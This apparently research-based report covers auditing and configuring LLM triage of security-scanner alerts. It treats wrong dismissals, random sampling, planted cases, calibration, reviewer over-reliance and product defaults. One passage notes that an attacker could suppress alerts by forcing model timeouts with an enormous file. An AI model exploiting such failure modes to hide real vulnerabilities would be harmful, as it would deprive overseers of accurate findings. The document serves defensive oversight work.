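Developers also misunderstand confidence scores. Of the comments about these scores that Steenhoek and colleagues collected, 44% described using them to rank alerts, and 39% showed confusion about what they meant. Of the comments about explanations, 42% said they were too long, and one developer usually read only a line or two. Explanations should therefore begin with the decisive evidence and a link to the code.

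In the newer tool that Johnson and colleagues tested, 11 of the 16 participants with usable logs followed links from steps in the data path to the corresponding lines of code, 106 times in all. The new version did not make people trust the assessments more. In interviews, participants said that the links helped them find and understand the problem, but that their trust depended on reading the code themselves. Teams want reviewers to read the code, though the study was too small to show whether doing so improved their verdicts.

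The result of a program analyser's check, as in the system that Li and colleagues built, would give the reviewer stronger evidence still.

### Warnings and judging first

Warnings are the most common remedy for over-reliance on AI-generated code, according to *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026). The phishing trial gives a reason to doubt that they work. Analysts who used AI knew that about one in 20 "not malicious" verdicts was wrong, but they still missed far more attacks than analysts working without it.

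Making people decide before they see the model's verdict has better support. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which this reduced over-reliance, though that research did not study security alerts. The phishing trial allows a rough estimate of the benefits and drawbacks. Suppose a model dismisses 100 alerts, five of them real, and a second person checks each alert where the first reviewer disagrees with the model.

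| First reviewer | Real alerts sent to a second person (of 5) | False alerts sent to a second person (of 95) |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the verdict first | 2.7 | 13 |
| Judges before seeing the verdict | 4.2 | 33 |

If reviewers judged each alert before seeing the model's verdict, they would catch about 1.5 more of the five real alerts, but the second person would have 20 more false ones to check. The extra checking is probably worthwhile for a flaw that could expose a customer database. This estimate assumes that reviewers do not change their answers once they see the verdict.

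Hiding the model's verdict from reviewers helps less when people and models find the same cases hard. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), people labelled images without seeing the model's answers. They were right on 66.3% of the images that the model had classified correctly, but on only 50.5% of those it had misclassified. If the same is true of code, reviewers will be less accurate on alerts the model has wrongly dismissed than on those it has judged correctly.

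### Arguing that the alert is real

Before closing an alert, a reviewer could also ask for the strongest case that it is real. In the Pillow example, the reviewer would ask which feature could pass a user's formula to `ImageMath.eval`, rather than whether the existing explanation sounds right. None of the studies here tested this on dismissals. The closest evidence comes from Rajhans's experiment, where results were better when people saw what would change the verdict. In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024), people who distrusted the AI more also tended to perform better, but that does not show that making someone more distrustful would help.

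A model can argue that almost any alert is real. In an earlier study of 20 people, Johnson and colleagues found that a fixed explanation format sometimes led the model to describe false positives as real vulnerabilities. An argument that an alert is real should therefore name a specific input and the path it would take, so the reviewer can check both.

### Planting known cases

A team can measure its own reviewers the way Bono measured the analysts. It takes alerts it knows are real, gives each a "likely false positive" label with a plausible explanation, and mixes them into the queue. The share of these labels that reviewers reject shows how often they catch a wrong dismissal. The planted alerts should be unfamiliar to the reviewers, and the team has to reopen any that the reviewers close.

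A few planted cases give only a rough estimate of reviewers' catch rate. If reviewers catch ten out of 20, their true rate could be anywhere from 27% to 73%. Planted cases might also keep reviewers alert, because reviewers would see wrong dismissals more often and learn when they had missed one, but none of these experiments tested this.

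## Auditing dismissals over time

Developers may complain about a needless alert, but a wrong dismissal gives them nothing to notice. The vulnerability is discovered only if someone attacks it, finds it another way, or rechecks the dismissed alert.

### What to record

An auditor who opens a dismissal a year later needs to know what the model had in front of it. GitHub suggests using the comment on a dismissal as justification in audits, but the comment is optional. A team that uses a model should save more:

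| Record | Use in an audit |
|---|---|
| Alert: rule, CWE, severity, file and reported path | Draw samples by type |
| Code version | See the code as it was at the time |
| Model and prompt version, with any stored reasons in the prompt | Find every verdict that shares a fault |
| Evidence cited, by file and line | Check the claim, and notice when those lines change |
| Verdict and score | Test whether low-scoring dismissals are wrong more often |
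| Approver, if any | Know whether a person looked |
| Date | Apply expiry dates and compare with later events |

GitHub's security researchers use a triage pipeline that saves the model's notes, including file and line references, in a database. One setting changes the model for all the pipeline's workflows. After such a change, a team that hasn't stored the model version with each verdict can't tell which model made which dismissals.

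The record should include the cited code as well as the model's description of it. FedRAMP, the US government programme that certifies cloud services for federal agencies, rules out generative AI output as a factual record of a system's state in its list of definitions (FedRAMP, 2026). If the model's explanation is that "line 40 checks the input", the auditor needs to see line 40 to verify it.

### Sampling the discard pile

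Lawyers have faced the same problem for years. In a US lawsuit, each side may have to search millions of documents for those the other side has requested. Grossman and Cormack, in *Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery*, describe software that sorts them. Normally nobody reads the documents it marks as irrelevant, so a relevant one among them can go unnoticed.

The usual check is an elusion test. Reveal's *Evaluate Classifier*, the manual for a document review product, explains that people read a sample of the documents that the model marked as not relevant. The elusion rate is the share of that sample that turns out to be relevant. For security alerts, the equivalent is the share of sampled dismissals that were wrong.

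To run the test on alerts, a team lists every dismissal from a given period, has a computer pick some at random, and asks a person to triage those alerts from scratch. The choice has to be random because an auditor who picks the dismissals that look doubtful will probably find more errors per hour, but can't use them to estimate the share of all dismissals that were wrong.

A sample of dismissed alerts can show how often the model dismisses real flaws, but not how often the scanner misses them, because it leaves out code that raised no alert. The law firm Sidley describes a patent case about a neck-worn fan in which the plaintiff had to sample the "null set", which included documents that no search term had matched. The equivalent in software would be to sample the unflagged code.

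### How many dismissals to review

If a share *p* of all dismissals is wrong, a random sample of *n* dismissals contains no wrong ones with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for *p* gives the largest share compatible, at the 95% level, with a sample with no wrong dismissals. For small *p*, this is about 3/*n*, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3. Finding no wrong dismissals in a sample of 100 therefore shows only that the share is probably below 3%.

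To show that it is below 1%, the team needs 299 dismissals without a single error. If the sample contains one error, it takes 473, and with two it takes 628. The team has to fix the sample size in advance, because stopping as soon as the numbers look good makes the result too favourable. (The 3/*n* rule gives a one-sided limit. The two-sided intervals quoted for the published tests are a little wider, about 3.7/*n* for a clean sample.)

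Small samples often miss a serious problem. The table gives the chance that a sample contains no errors. The shares other than 1% come from the earlier example of 1,000 alerts.

| True wrong-dismissal share | 50 reviewed | 100 reviewed | 299 reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13% (SQL injection) | 94% | 88% | 68% |
| 1% | 61% | 37% | 5% |
| 2.6% (all types) | 27% | 7% | under 0.1% |
| 9.1% (weak hashing) | 1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

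The calculation assumes the total number of dismissals is much larger than the sample. If a team has only 866 dismissals, 245 clean reviews are enough to show that fewer than nine (about 1%) are wrong. A team can also spread the work by reviewing 75 dismissals a quarter and combining a year's results. That works only if the model, prompt, scanner and mix of alerts stay much the same.

The sample sizes that review software calculates can be too small for rare errors. In an example from JD Supra's *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample*, the software calculates a sample of 383 for 100,000 documents, based on 95% confidence and a margin of five percentage points. If 123 of the 383 are relevant, this gives a useful estimate that 27% to 37% of all the documents are relevant. But if only 1% of the documents were relevant, the sample would contain about four relevant ones, too few to measure what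 share of the relevant documents a model finds. ACEDS's *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation Part II*, from an association of e-discovery specialists, gives this problem as one reason elusion tests have become popular.

But the miss rate can be high even when the elusion rate is low. Suppose a model keeps 78 real alerts and dismisses 866 others, and a reviewer checks 299 of the dismissals and finds them all correct. By the simple rule, up to 1% of the 866 dismissals, or about nine, could still be wrong. If nine were wrong, the model would have missed nine of 87 real alerts, just over 10%. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that an elusion sample alone can make a search look more complete than it was, and recommends sampling the reviewed documents too. A triage team should also check how many of the kept alerts are real, because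 the miss rate depends on the number of real alerts kept as well as the number dismissed.

### Sampling by type and severity

A simple random sample of dismissals consists mostly of the alert types the scanner reports most often. If weak-hashing alerts make up a tenth of the dismissals, a sample of 100 will contain only about ten of them, although models can be far worse at judging that type. The team can instead group the dismissals by CWE and severity and draw a random sample from each group, with larger samples where errors are likely or would do the most harm.

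The sample then no longer matches the groups' true proportions, so the team has to weight the results. If group *i* has *N<sub>i</sub>* dismissals and the auditor finds *x<sub>i</sub>* real alerts among *n<sub>i</sub>* reviewed, the estimated number of wrong dismissals in that group is *N<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub>*/*n<sub>i</sub>*. Adding these estimates and dividing by the total number of dismissals gives the estimated share of all dismissals that were wrong.

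Suppose a team dismisses 900 injection alerts and 100 weak-hashing alerts. It reviews 100 of the dismissed injection alerts and finds one real alert, then reviews 50 of the dismissed hashing alerts and finds ten. Pooling the two samples gives 11 errors in 150, or 7.3%. Weighting each error rate by the size of its group gives an estimated nine wrong dismissals among the injection alerts and 20 among the hashing alerts, or 2.9% of the 1,000.

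Sampling works badly for SQL injection, where wrong dismissals may be rare and very damaging. Showing that fewer than 0.13% of these dismissals are wrong would take about 2,300 reviews without finding an error, and most teams won't have that many to review. They could instead review every SQL injection dismissal or test the model on known cases.

### When the auditor is wrong

The calculations so far don't account for auditors' mistakes. The two people who labelled the OSS-Fuzz alerts for Xiong and Zhang initially agreed on only 43 of 50, which is consistent with each of them mislabelling about 8% of the alerts.

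If 2.6% of dismissals are wrong and the auditor misjudges 8% of all alerts, the audit will find that 10% are wrong, and most of those will be false positives that the auditor misjudged. A second person should therefore check every dismissal that the auditor calls wrong, and the auditor should have to name the input and path that make the flaw real.

An auditor who can see the model's verdict may simply agree with it and miss a wrong dismissal, which makes a clean sample less reassuring. In the phishing trial, analysts missed 46% of malicious emails. If auditors missed the same share of wrong dismissals, 299 reviews that found none would show only that the share of wrong dismissals was below about 1.9%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take around 550 such reviews. Auditors should therefore not see the verdict or its explanation at first. The team should also mix in some alerts that the model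 kept, because an auditor who knows that every alert is a dismissal can guess the verdict.

### Planting known vulnerabilities

A team can measure the miss rate directly by planting alerts it knows to be real and counting how many the model dismisses. If the model keeps 29 out of 29, its miss rate on such alerts is probably below 10%, the highest rate that companies will accept according to the Tencent study. If 10% of all alerts are real, the team would have to review about 290 randomly sampled alerts to find 29 real ones.

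Xiong and Zhang ran a test of this kind when they gave their agent 1,415 vulnerable programs. At 15 cents per alert, it would cost about $210, since the answers are known and nobody has to review the results. In the payment card industry, the PCI Security Standards Council's *ASV Program Guide* (2010) similarly requires companies that scan merchants' networks to pass a yearly check on a test network.

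The measured miss rate depends on which cases the team plants, since a set of only SQL injection or only weak hashing cases would give a misleading overall figure. Even a large planted set can fail to reveal a rare error. If the model's true miss rate is 1.1%, the agent's rate for SQL injection, it has a 33% chance of getting all of 100 planted cases right.

Public benchmarks are a poor source of test cases because models may have seen the answers. The team's own repaired vulnerabilities are a better source. The team can restore the old code in a separate copy, run the scanner and use the alerts it raises. The copy must not contain the later fix or any discussion of it, or an agent could look up the answer. Xiong and Zhang switched off web browsing for this reason, although in a trial on 50 safe programs the agent got 41 right with browsing and 43 without it. The test should also use the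 same prompt and stored reasons as the real system, since these can cause wrong dismissals too.

Somebody managed to find the flaws that have since been repaired, so they may be easier to find than those still in the code. Auditors therefore still need the random sample, even if the model scores well on planted cases.

### Tracing later discoveries back

A real flaw may turn up later through a new CVE, a penetration test (an authorised attack on the system) or a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reports. The team should then search its old alerts for the same code or package. The case is a triage error only if the model dismissed an alert about the flaw, not if the scanner never raised one or if the model kept the alert and nobody repaired the flaw.

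These back-checks provide the strongest evidence about individual cases, because someone has usually shown that an attack works. They are much less reliable for estimating how often the model errs. If testers find 12 flaws that the scanner had flagged and the model had dismissed three of them, the miss rate appears to be 25%, but the 95% interval runs from about 5% to 57%. Testers also spend most of their time on the exposed parts of a system, and their reports may come long after the dismissal, so back-checks may find no errors even when the model has made some.

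FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) tells cloud providers to look for vulnerabilities through bug bounties, penetration tests and incident response as well as scanning. It also requires them to treat failures of their detection and response process as vulnerabilities. If such failures include a model's wrong dismissals, the provider has to repair both the flaw in the code and whatever led the model to dismiss it.

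### Asking a second model

A second model can recheck every dismissal cheaply. If two models each missed 22% of real alerts and their errors were independent, both would miss only 5%. But models often make the same errors. Xiong and Zhang examined 59 safe programs for which both SWE-agent and OpenHands had wrongly kept the alert. If both were using Claude Sonnet 4, as seems likely, SWE-agent made about 83 such mistakes among 1,325 safe programs and OpenHands made about 197. If those mistakes had been independent, the two would have had about 12 programs in common.

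That comparison involves one model in two agent programs, and needless alerts rather than wrong dismissals, so it probably overstates how many errors two different models would share. But the models tested on SastBench did tend to fail on the same cases, so agreement between two models is not a substitute for human review.

The second model is more useful for choosing which dismissals people should review. The team can review every dismissal on which the models disagree and a random sample of the rest. The weighted estimate stays valid, and the random sample shows how often both models are wrong.

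### What should reopen a dismissal

An audit checks whether a dismissal was right when the model made it. Some dismissals become wrong later, so the team also needs rules for reopening them.

| Event | Dismissals to reopen |
|---|---|
| Changed code | Those that cite the changed lines or a function that now behaves differently |
| New dependency version | Those about the package, and those that rely on a protection it provides |
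| Known exploitation | All dismissals of the same CVE |
| New model or prompt | Those on which the new verdict differs from the old one |
| Error found in a similar case | Those with the same stored reason, or the same rule and cited function |

A record of the evidence cited for each dismissal lets the team reopen only the alerts that an edit might affect. If 40 dismissals rely on the function `clean()` and someone edits it, the team can reopen those 40 and leave the others closed. Reopening every alert in a file after each edit would fill the queue again.

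This doesn't work for "not reachable" verdicts, because a new call elsewhere in the code can make one wrong without changing the cited lines. Endor Labs' *FedRAMP 2026 vulnerability rules make reachability a requirement* lists an assessor's conditions for accepting such verdicts. The tool must distinguish "not reachable" from "could not determine", the verdict must hold for attacks from any source, not just the internet, and the tool must raise an alert when a code change makes the flaw reachable. Endor Labs sells reachability analysis, so it has an interest in strict rules, but the last condition addresses what went wrong in the Pillow example. Meeting that condition in practice means repeating the analysis for each release.

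Known exploitation of a vulnerability calls for a quicker response, because it raises the expected loss even if the dismissal is no more likely to be wrong. FedRAMP recommends repairing flaws on the US government's list of exploited vulnerabilities by the listed dates, even if the provider has fully mitigated them. A team could apply the same caution by having a person check every dismissed alert that involves a vulnerability on the list.

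When a new model becomes available, the team should run it first on the planted cases, then on old dismissals. Rerunning 866 dismissals at 15 cents each would cost about $130. If the new model changes a verdict, a person should review the alert, because the old verdict may still be right. If the team reopens alerts because it found an error in a similar case, a person should review them directly, since a model given the same stored reason may well repeat the mistake.

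### Payment card and federal rules

Some rules make false-positive verdicts expire even if nothing has changed. Companies that handle payment cards must have an approved vendor scan their internet-facing systems every quarter, and they can dispute findings they consider false. The PCI Security Standards Council's 2010 guide forbids the vendor from carrying the outcome of a dispute into the next quarter. The customer must verify or resubmit the evidence, and the vendor must evaluate it again.

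Scanning vendors describe the same restriction. In Alert Logic's *Set permanent PCI Scan Dispute?*, a customer asks to exempt certain findings permanently, and the company replies that the council forbids it. According to Qualys' *Submit False Positive Requests*, an approved false positive expires after 90 days. If a scan then detects the flaw again, the customer fails until Qualys approves a new request.

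The council's guide has other rules that would suit a triage model. The vendor must leave disputes in the report and name the engineer who handled each one, and customers must say when, where and how they obtained their evidence. If the vendor checks its reports automatically, people should regularly review a random sample of them. These rules cover network scans of card systems, so they don't bind a team that uses a model to triage SAST alerts.

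A repeated review can also become a formality. Alert Logic's *PCI Scan Disputes* describes a "Prefill" option that copies comments and evidence from an earlier dispute. A customer can use it to resubmit last quarter's evidence without checking that it is still valid.

FedRAMP's *What is the process for handling false positives*, an undated help page for its older process, tells providers to re-evaluate false positives at least annually. New rules become mandatory on 7 December 2026, with a grace period until 7 March 2027, according to a FedRAMP notice (2026). Their section on evaluation, *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (FedRAMP, 2026), recommends that providers determine whether a detected vulnerability is a false positive, but does not explicitly tell them to revisit old verdicts.

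The yearly check may therefore disappear. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2025), an earlier version of the new rules, let approved providers ignore existing requirements that refer to formal action plans, where providers listed their false positives. However, the new rules recommend repeating detection at intervals from one week to six months, depending on the system. Providers that evaluate each repeated finding afresh will check old verdicts more often than before, but those whose software suppresses previously dismissed findings may not check them at all.

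FedRAMP's definition of a false positive includes vulnerable code that is present but not loaded or running. Someone can switch that code on later, so a dismissal that was correct at first can become wrong. FedRAMP warns that providers who carelessly classify vulnerabilities as unlikely to be exploitable are more likely to suffer an attack, and that reckless or deliberate misclassification will affect their certification.

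### A quarterly audit, worked through

Suppose a model dismisses 2,000 alerts in a quarter and keeps others, 150 of which the team confirms as real. These numbers are invented, but the proportions are similar to those in the earlier examples.

Before looking at any alerts, the team writes down its groups and sample sizes. FedRAMP's *Continuous Monitoring Playbook* (2025) similarly requires providers that scan only a sample of identical servers to get an official's approval for their method before using it. The team then draws 300 dismissals at random within the groups and mixes in 60 alerts that the model kept. The auditors see each alert and the code, but not the model's verdict.

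One reviewer judges that 30 of the 300 dismissed alerts are real. A second reviewer asks for a specific input and path for each of the 30, and the two agree that seven are real.

| Group | Dismissed | Reviewed | Real | Estimated wrong dismissals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injection, high severity | 300 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Weak cryptography and hashing | 200 | 50 | 5 | 20 |
| Other, medium or high severity | 500 | 100 | 2 | 10 |
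| Low severity | 1,000 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 2,000 | 300 | 7 | 30 |

After weighting, an estimated 30 of the 2,000 dismissals were wrong, or 1.5%. The unweighted share, seven in 300, would have been 2.3%. The model kept 150 real alerts and dismissed about 30, so its estimated miss rate is 17%.

The groups with zeros in the table may still contain wrong dismissals, because only a sample of each was checked. At the 95% confidence level, there could be up to seven among the injection alerts and up to 56 among the low-severity alerts. The latter is almost twice the estimate for all dismissed alerts combined.

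The team also runs the model on 40 planted cases from its own history. The model dismisses six, a miss rate of 15% (confidence interval 6% to 30%). This is consistent with the 17% found in the sample, though neither figure is precise. Five of the six misses concern weak cryptography, which also had the worst results in the sample.

Finally, the team traces an SQL injection flaw that a penetration tester reported to an alert the model had dismissed two quarters earlier. The model had relied on a stored reason, which said that `clean()` makes input safe. The team deletes the reason and finds 14 other dismissals that relied on it, all of which a person then reviews.

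At ten minutes per review, the 360 alerts take 60 hours and second opinions on 30 alerts take another five, for about $6,500 at $100 an hour. Reviewing all 2,000 dismissals would have cost about $33,000. The team reopens the seven wrong dismissals and decides to review the 150 unchecked weak-cryptography dismissals. If 10% of those are also real, it will find about 15 more vulnerabilities for roughly $170 each. For the next quarter, it raises the low-severity sample from 50 to 200. If that sample contains no wrong dismissals and the group is the same size, at most 13 could remain in the group, with the same 95% confidence.

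## Choosing defaults for automated dismissal

An audit finds wrong dismissals after the model has made them. The number of wrong dismissals depends on the team's settings for what a "false positive" verdict does to an alert, who has to agree with it, and how long it lasts.

### What the products do by default

In most leading products, the model's verdict does not close the alert. GitLab adds a badge. Datadog shows the verdict with the alert and lets users filter out false positives, according to its *AI-Enhanced Static Code Analysis*. Semgrep's *Triage and remediate findings* describes a separate status, "provisionally ignored", which a person can change to "ignored" or "to fix". The exception is the feature described in Checkmarx's *SAST Findings Analysis*, which removes the alert from the results.

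| Product | Effect of a "false positive" verdict | On by default? | What stays visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | Badge, score and explanation | No, both the group and the project must enable it | Every alert |
| Datadog | Assessment and explanation | The filter is off until a user turns it on | Every alert, unless the user filters |
| Semgrep | "Provisionally ignored" status | Only for teams that have enabled its AI features | The alert, under its own status |
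| Checkmarx | Removal from the results | No | Only the alerts the model considers real |

GitLab (2026) made its feature generally available in March 2026. A project's security managers, maintainers and owners can turn it on. GitLab's *Manage security configuration profiles* describes three presets that these users can apply to many projects at once. "Conservative" analyses high and critical alerts on request. "Standard" automatically analyses alerts of medium severity and above, and "Proactive" analyses every alert.

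By default, GitLab analyses only critical and high alerts, while Checkmarx never analyses critical ones and always shows them. Both choices make sense, because GitLab's verdict adds a badge that people can ignore if it's wrong, whereas Checkmarx's can remove the alert from view. But an alert's severity doesn't predict how well a model will judge it. Xiong and Zhang's agent was least accurate on weak hashing, which Checkmarx's exemption doesn't cover if the scanner rates it below critical.

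Checkmarx also keeps the first verdict on an alert and applies it to later scans without another analysis. Checkmarx warns in its manual that a scan may show few or no findings because the model filtered them out earlier. Individual projects and scans can override the company-wide setting, so a security team has to check all three levels to know where the filter is on.

GitLab doesn't list the model's score among the criteria for its automatic dismissal policies, so a team that wants to close every alert scored above 80% has to write its own program. By default, only owners can create a policy. Each policy change goes through a merge request, which lets others review it, and the bot leaves a note on every alert it closes.

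These policies also apply to alerts that a person has already marked "confirmed", so a broad rule can dismiss a vulnerability that someone has verified. One of GitLab's own samples, meant to accept the risk of a family of flaws in the Java logging library Log4j, is too broad. It dismisses everything that matches `CVE-2021-44*`, but CVE numbers are not grouped by product, so the pattern also covers unrelated flaws in other software. It doesn't cover CVE-2021-45046, which is a Log4j flaw.

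In Semgrep, a team can get a similar effect by writing a memory for the model. One memory can cover every finding in a directory, and Semgrep compares writing one to writing a triage policy. When an administrator dismisses an alert and explains why, Semgrep tries to turn the explanation into a memory that takes effect immediately, without a second person's review. A team that requires approval for dismissals should therefore require it for memories too.

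### Two meanings of GitLab's score

GitLab labels an alert "likely false positive" at a score of 80% or more, "possible false positive" from 60% to 79%, and "likely not a false positive" below that. GitLab's manual describes the score first as the likelihood that the alert is a false positive, and later as an estimate of how likely the assessment is to be correct.

The two definitions can give different scores for the same alert. If the model is 95% sure that an alert is real, the score is 5% under the first definition and 95% under the second. A program that closed every alert scoring above 80% would work as intended under the first definition, but under the second it would also close the alerts that the model is most certain are real.

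The labels fit the first definition, and so does the score resetting to zero when the badge is removed. GitLab's *Secret false positive detection*, the manual for a similar feature that covers leaked passwords and keys, uses only the first definition. Even under that definition, the labels are odd, because if the score were a probability, an alert at 55% would be more likely false than real, yet GitLab labels it "likely not a false positive". Before using the score in a program, a team should run the model on a few plainly real alerts and check whether they score high or low.

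### Label, rank, hide or close

Labeling an alert leaves it in place, and ranking moves it down the queue. Hiding it removes it from a developer's view but leaves it open for someone else, and closing it ends the work on it.

Semgrep's noise filter can hide alerts from a pull request, GitHub's name for a proposed code change. Normally, Semgrep comments on the pull request when the change contains a possible flaw. With the filter on, it withholds the comment if the model classifies the alert as a false positive, but the security team can still find the alert on a separate page. A team can instead choose to show the comment with a note on why the alert may be safe to ignore.

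The note may persuade the developer to ignore a real flaw, but withholding the comment keeps the alert from the person who knows the code best. Hiding the alert also works only if somebody reads the separate page. Otherwise, nobody will act on it, although the records show it as open.

Semgrep recommends the filter because, it says, the model is over 95% accurate in categorising findings as false positives, but it doesn't report what share of real vulnerabilities the model dismisses. Ranking alerts is the safer default because it keeps all of them visible.

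### Timeouts, malformed answers and "unsure"

A model sometimes returns no usable verdict, and the software then has to keep or drop the alert. Keeping it is much safer, as the test of QASecClaw shows. Ameen and colleagues sent the alerts to the model in about 122 batches of 15 files. Between 10 and 15 batches failed, mostly because of network interruptions, and the system kept every alert in them.

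About 69% of the alerts in that test were real. If the batches that failed because of a network fault had the same mix, dropping them would have hidden roughly 100 to 160 real vulnerabilities, compared with the 40 that the model wrongly dismissed.

Keeping the alerts also leaves false ones in place. If the failed batches had the same mix, they contained at least 46 false alerts, and only 64 false alerts remained at the end of the test. Most of those 64 may therefore have been alerts that never got a verdict. Retrying failed calls would probably have removed many of them.

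According to Semgrep's *Why are some of my findings in Open status*, an alert stays open if the model's analysis takes too long. If a "false positive" verdict arrives later, Semgrep flags the alert but does not change its status. If alerts were dropped whenever the model failed, an attacker could make them disappear by causing a timeout, for instance with an enormous file.

A model should also be able to answer "unsure", because otherwise it has to guess. The open-source tool *sast-triage* allows three verdicts, "benign", "exploitable" and "uncertain", but its automatic check stops a code change only for "exploitable". An uncertain alert stays in the report while the change proceeds. This default is reasonable for a minor flaw but risky for a possible SQL injection.

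When an AI agent sorts a project's issues (its list of tasks and bug reports) on GitHub, the team can set a confidence level below which the agent's changes wait for a person's approval. A triage system could treat uncertain dismissals the same way. The team should also track the share of "unsure" verdicts, because a sudden rise may mean that the model has lost access to files it needs.

### Different rules for different weaknesses

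A single threshold for all alerts would treat SQL injection and weak hashing alike, although models judge them very differently. The published results for QASecClaw make it possible to calculate what the model did with each type:

| Type of weakness | False alerts dismissed | Real alerts dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 157 of 170 | 0 of 253 |
| Cross-site scripting | 105 of 108 | 0 of 202 |
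| Path traversal | 92 of 106 | 1 of 120 |
| Command injection | 84 of 109 | 2 of 117 |
| Trust boundary violation | 26 of 26 | 33 of 68 |
| Weak hashing | None to dismiss | 3 of 89 |
| Weak cryptography | None to dismiss | 1 of 130 |

Trust boundary violations, in which a program mixes trusted and untrusted data, account for 33 of the 40 wrong dismissals. (Ameen and colleagues give 48, but Semgrep never flagged 15 of them.) Excluding this type from automated dismissal would have cut the wrong dismissals to seven and left only 26 more false alerts in the queue.

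The scanner raised no false alerts about weak hashing or weak cryptography, so the model could only make things worse by dismissing real ones. A team should switch the model off for any rule whose alerts are already nearly always right. The rules that qualify will vary with the scanner's configuration, since Semgrep did raise false alerts about weak cryptography in Xiong and Zhang's scan.

Products offer limited control of this kind. GitLab's *[Crawl] Automated Triage and Remediation (API)*, a planning document, proposes settings by severity and by type of weakness. However, its three presets differ only by severity and by whether the analysis runs automatically. Datadog's model reads other files only for injection rules, and Datadog doesn't assess findings from a customer's own rules.

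Changing the prompt can have the same effect as changing a threshold. In *Using LLMs to filter out false positives from static code analysis*, Maring and Qian describe how Datadog tested prompts on the OWASP Benchmark. Prompts that filtered out more false positives also risked missing more real flaws, and Datadog chose a balance between the two. A bank with a public website might prefer a different balance from a company that writes internal tools, but the post doesn't give the miss rate or the removal rate, which customers would need to judge whether Datadog's choice suits them.

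### Setting a threshold from a team's own alerts

If a model's scores are calibrated, about 90% of the alerts it scores as 90% likely to be false positives are false positives. Raw scores often aren't based on observed outcomes. A model may generate the number as text or pick a grade by following a written rule, as in *ZeroFalse*. Until someone compares the scores with outcomes, a score of 90% means only that the model rates the alert as more likely to be a false positive than one it scores at 80%.

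To make the comparison, the team needs a random sample of all the alerts the model has judged, including those it kept, labelled by people who haven't seen its verdicts. Old dismissals are unsuitable because many were made for reasons other than the alert being a false positive. In this invented example, a team labels 600 alerts, of which 120 are real, and groups them by the model's score. The last column applies the earlier decision rule, assuming that a review costs $16.67 and reviewers never miss anything.

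| Score (claimed chance of being false) | Alerts | Real | Share real | Dismissing pays if the expected loss is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95–100% | 200 | 8 | 4% | $417 |
| 90–94% | 150 | 21 | 14% | $119 |
| 80–89% | 100 | 25 | 25% | $67 |
| 60–79% | 80 | 28 | 35% | $48 |
| Below 60% | 70 | 38 | 54% | $31 |

If the scores were calibrated, 6% to 10% of the alerts in the second row would be real, but 14% are. The simplest way to calibrate the scores is to replace each one with the share of real alerts observed in its group, so the team treats an alert scored at 92% as having a 14% chance of being real.

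If a missed flaw costs $150 on average, dismissing alerts saves money only in the top group, so the team should set the threshold at 95%. The invented model would then dismiss 40% of the false alerts and 7% of the real ones. With a threshold of 80%, where GitLab's "likely false positive" label begins, it would dismiss 83% of the false alerts and 45% of the real ones.

The team has to look at each group separately. The 150 alerts with scores between 90% and 94% have an expected loss of $21 each, which is more than a review costs, so the team would do better to review them. If the team looked only at the average for all 350 alerts with a score of 90% or more, it would dismiss these alerts too, because 8.3% of the 350 are real and the average expected loss is about $12 per alert, less than the cost of a review. That average is low only because of the top group.

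These figures are uncertain because the sample is small. With eight real alerts in 200, the true share could be as high as about 7%. The team should also test the threshold on new alerts, because it may do worse on them than on the alerts used to choose it, as Liu and Gao's best instruction did.

The team needs a separate table for each type of weakness, at least for those whose alerts it plans to close automatically. Planted vulnerabilities can't supply data missing from these tables, because adding them raises the share of real alerts in every group. The team can still use them to check the miss rate at a threshold it has already chosen.

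Calibration also goes out of date. If the share of real alerts changes but the model scores real and false alerts as before, the odds in each group change in proportion:

new odds = old odds × (new base odds / old base odds)

In the top group, the odds that an alert is real are 1:24, so 4% of dismissals would be wrong. If a better scanner raises the base rate of real alerts from 20% to 33%, the base odds double from 1:4 to 1:2. The odds in the top group then double to 1:12, and 7.7% of those dismissals would be wrong. A new model or prompt can change the scores themselves, so it requires a new labelled sample.

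A calibrated score can still be useless. If the model gave all 600 alerts a score of 80%, the scores would be perfectly calibrated, since 80% of them are false positives, but they wouldn't help the team choose which alerts to dismiss.

### Second reviewers

GitHub has the most developed approval step, and it applies to people. When delegated alert dismissal is on, anyone with write access to a repository must request a dismissal, which an organisation owner or security manager approves or denies (GitHub, *Delegated alert dismissal*). The request must include a comment (GitHub, *Delegated alert dismissal for code scanning and secret scanning*, 2025). If the reviewer denies the request, the alert stays open, and the exchange appears in the alert's timeline and the audit log.

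Delegated alert dismissal is off until someone enables "Prevent direct alert dismissals". According to GitHub's *Enabling delegated alert dismissal for code scanning*, owners, security managers and repository administrators can enable it, and an owner can enforce it so that individual repositories can't switch it off.

Even when dismissals require approval, owners and security managers can still dismiss alerts on their own. A triage program running under one of their accounts probably could too, so it should have an account that can only request dismissals. Turning on the approval requirement also doesn't change earlier dismissals, so a team that distrusts its old verdicts still has to audit them.

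### Expiry and merging

A dismissal's expiry date should depend on what could make the verdict wrong. A "not reachable" verdict should expire sooner than one based on a single function, because changes elsewhere in the code can invalidate it. Checkmarx reuses the first verdict on later scans, which is risky when that verdict depends on more than the flagged function.

The team also has to decide whether a dismissed alert can still block a merge, the step that adds a code change to the main version. In Semgrep, a "provisionally ignored" alert still blocks the merge if its rule is on the team's blocking list, so a person has to look before the code goes in. GitLab's *Design*, a discussion of its automatic dismissal policies, assumes instead that alerts a policy dismisses do not trigger a security approval.

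*AI Scan for pull requests generally available* (2026) says that findings from GitHub's AI scanner are advisory and cannot block a merge, so a false alarm from the model can't hold up a developer. Wrongly dismissing a real flaw deserves at least as much caution, because it can let a vulnerability through. The model's verdict alone should not unblock a merge where the flaw could do serious damage.

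### A default policy for three classes

The following policy applies these choices to three kinds of alert. The time limits are judgement calls, and a team with its own data should adjust them.

| | SQL injection | Weak hashing | Unreachable dependency |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model may | Label and rank | Describe what the hash is for | Hide the alert |
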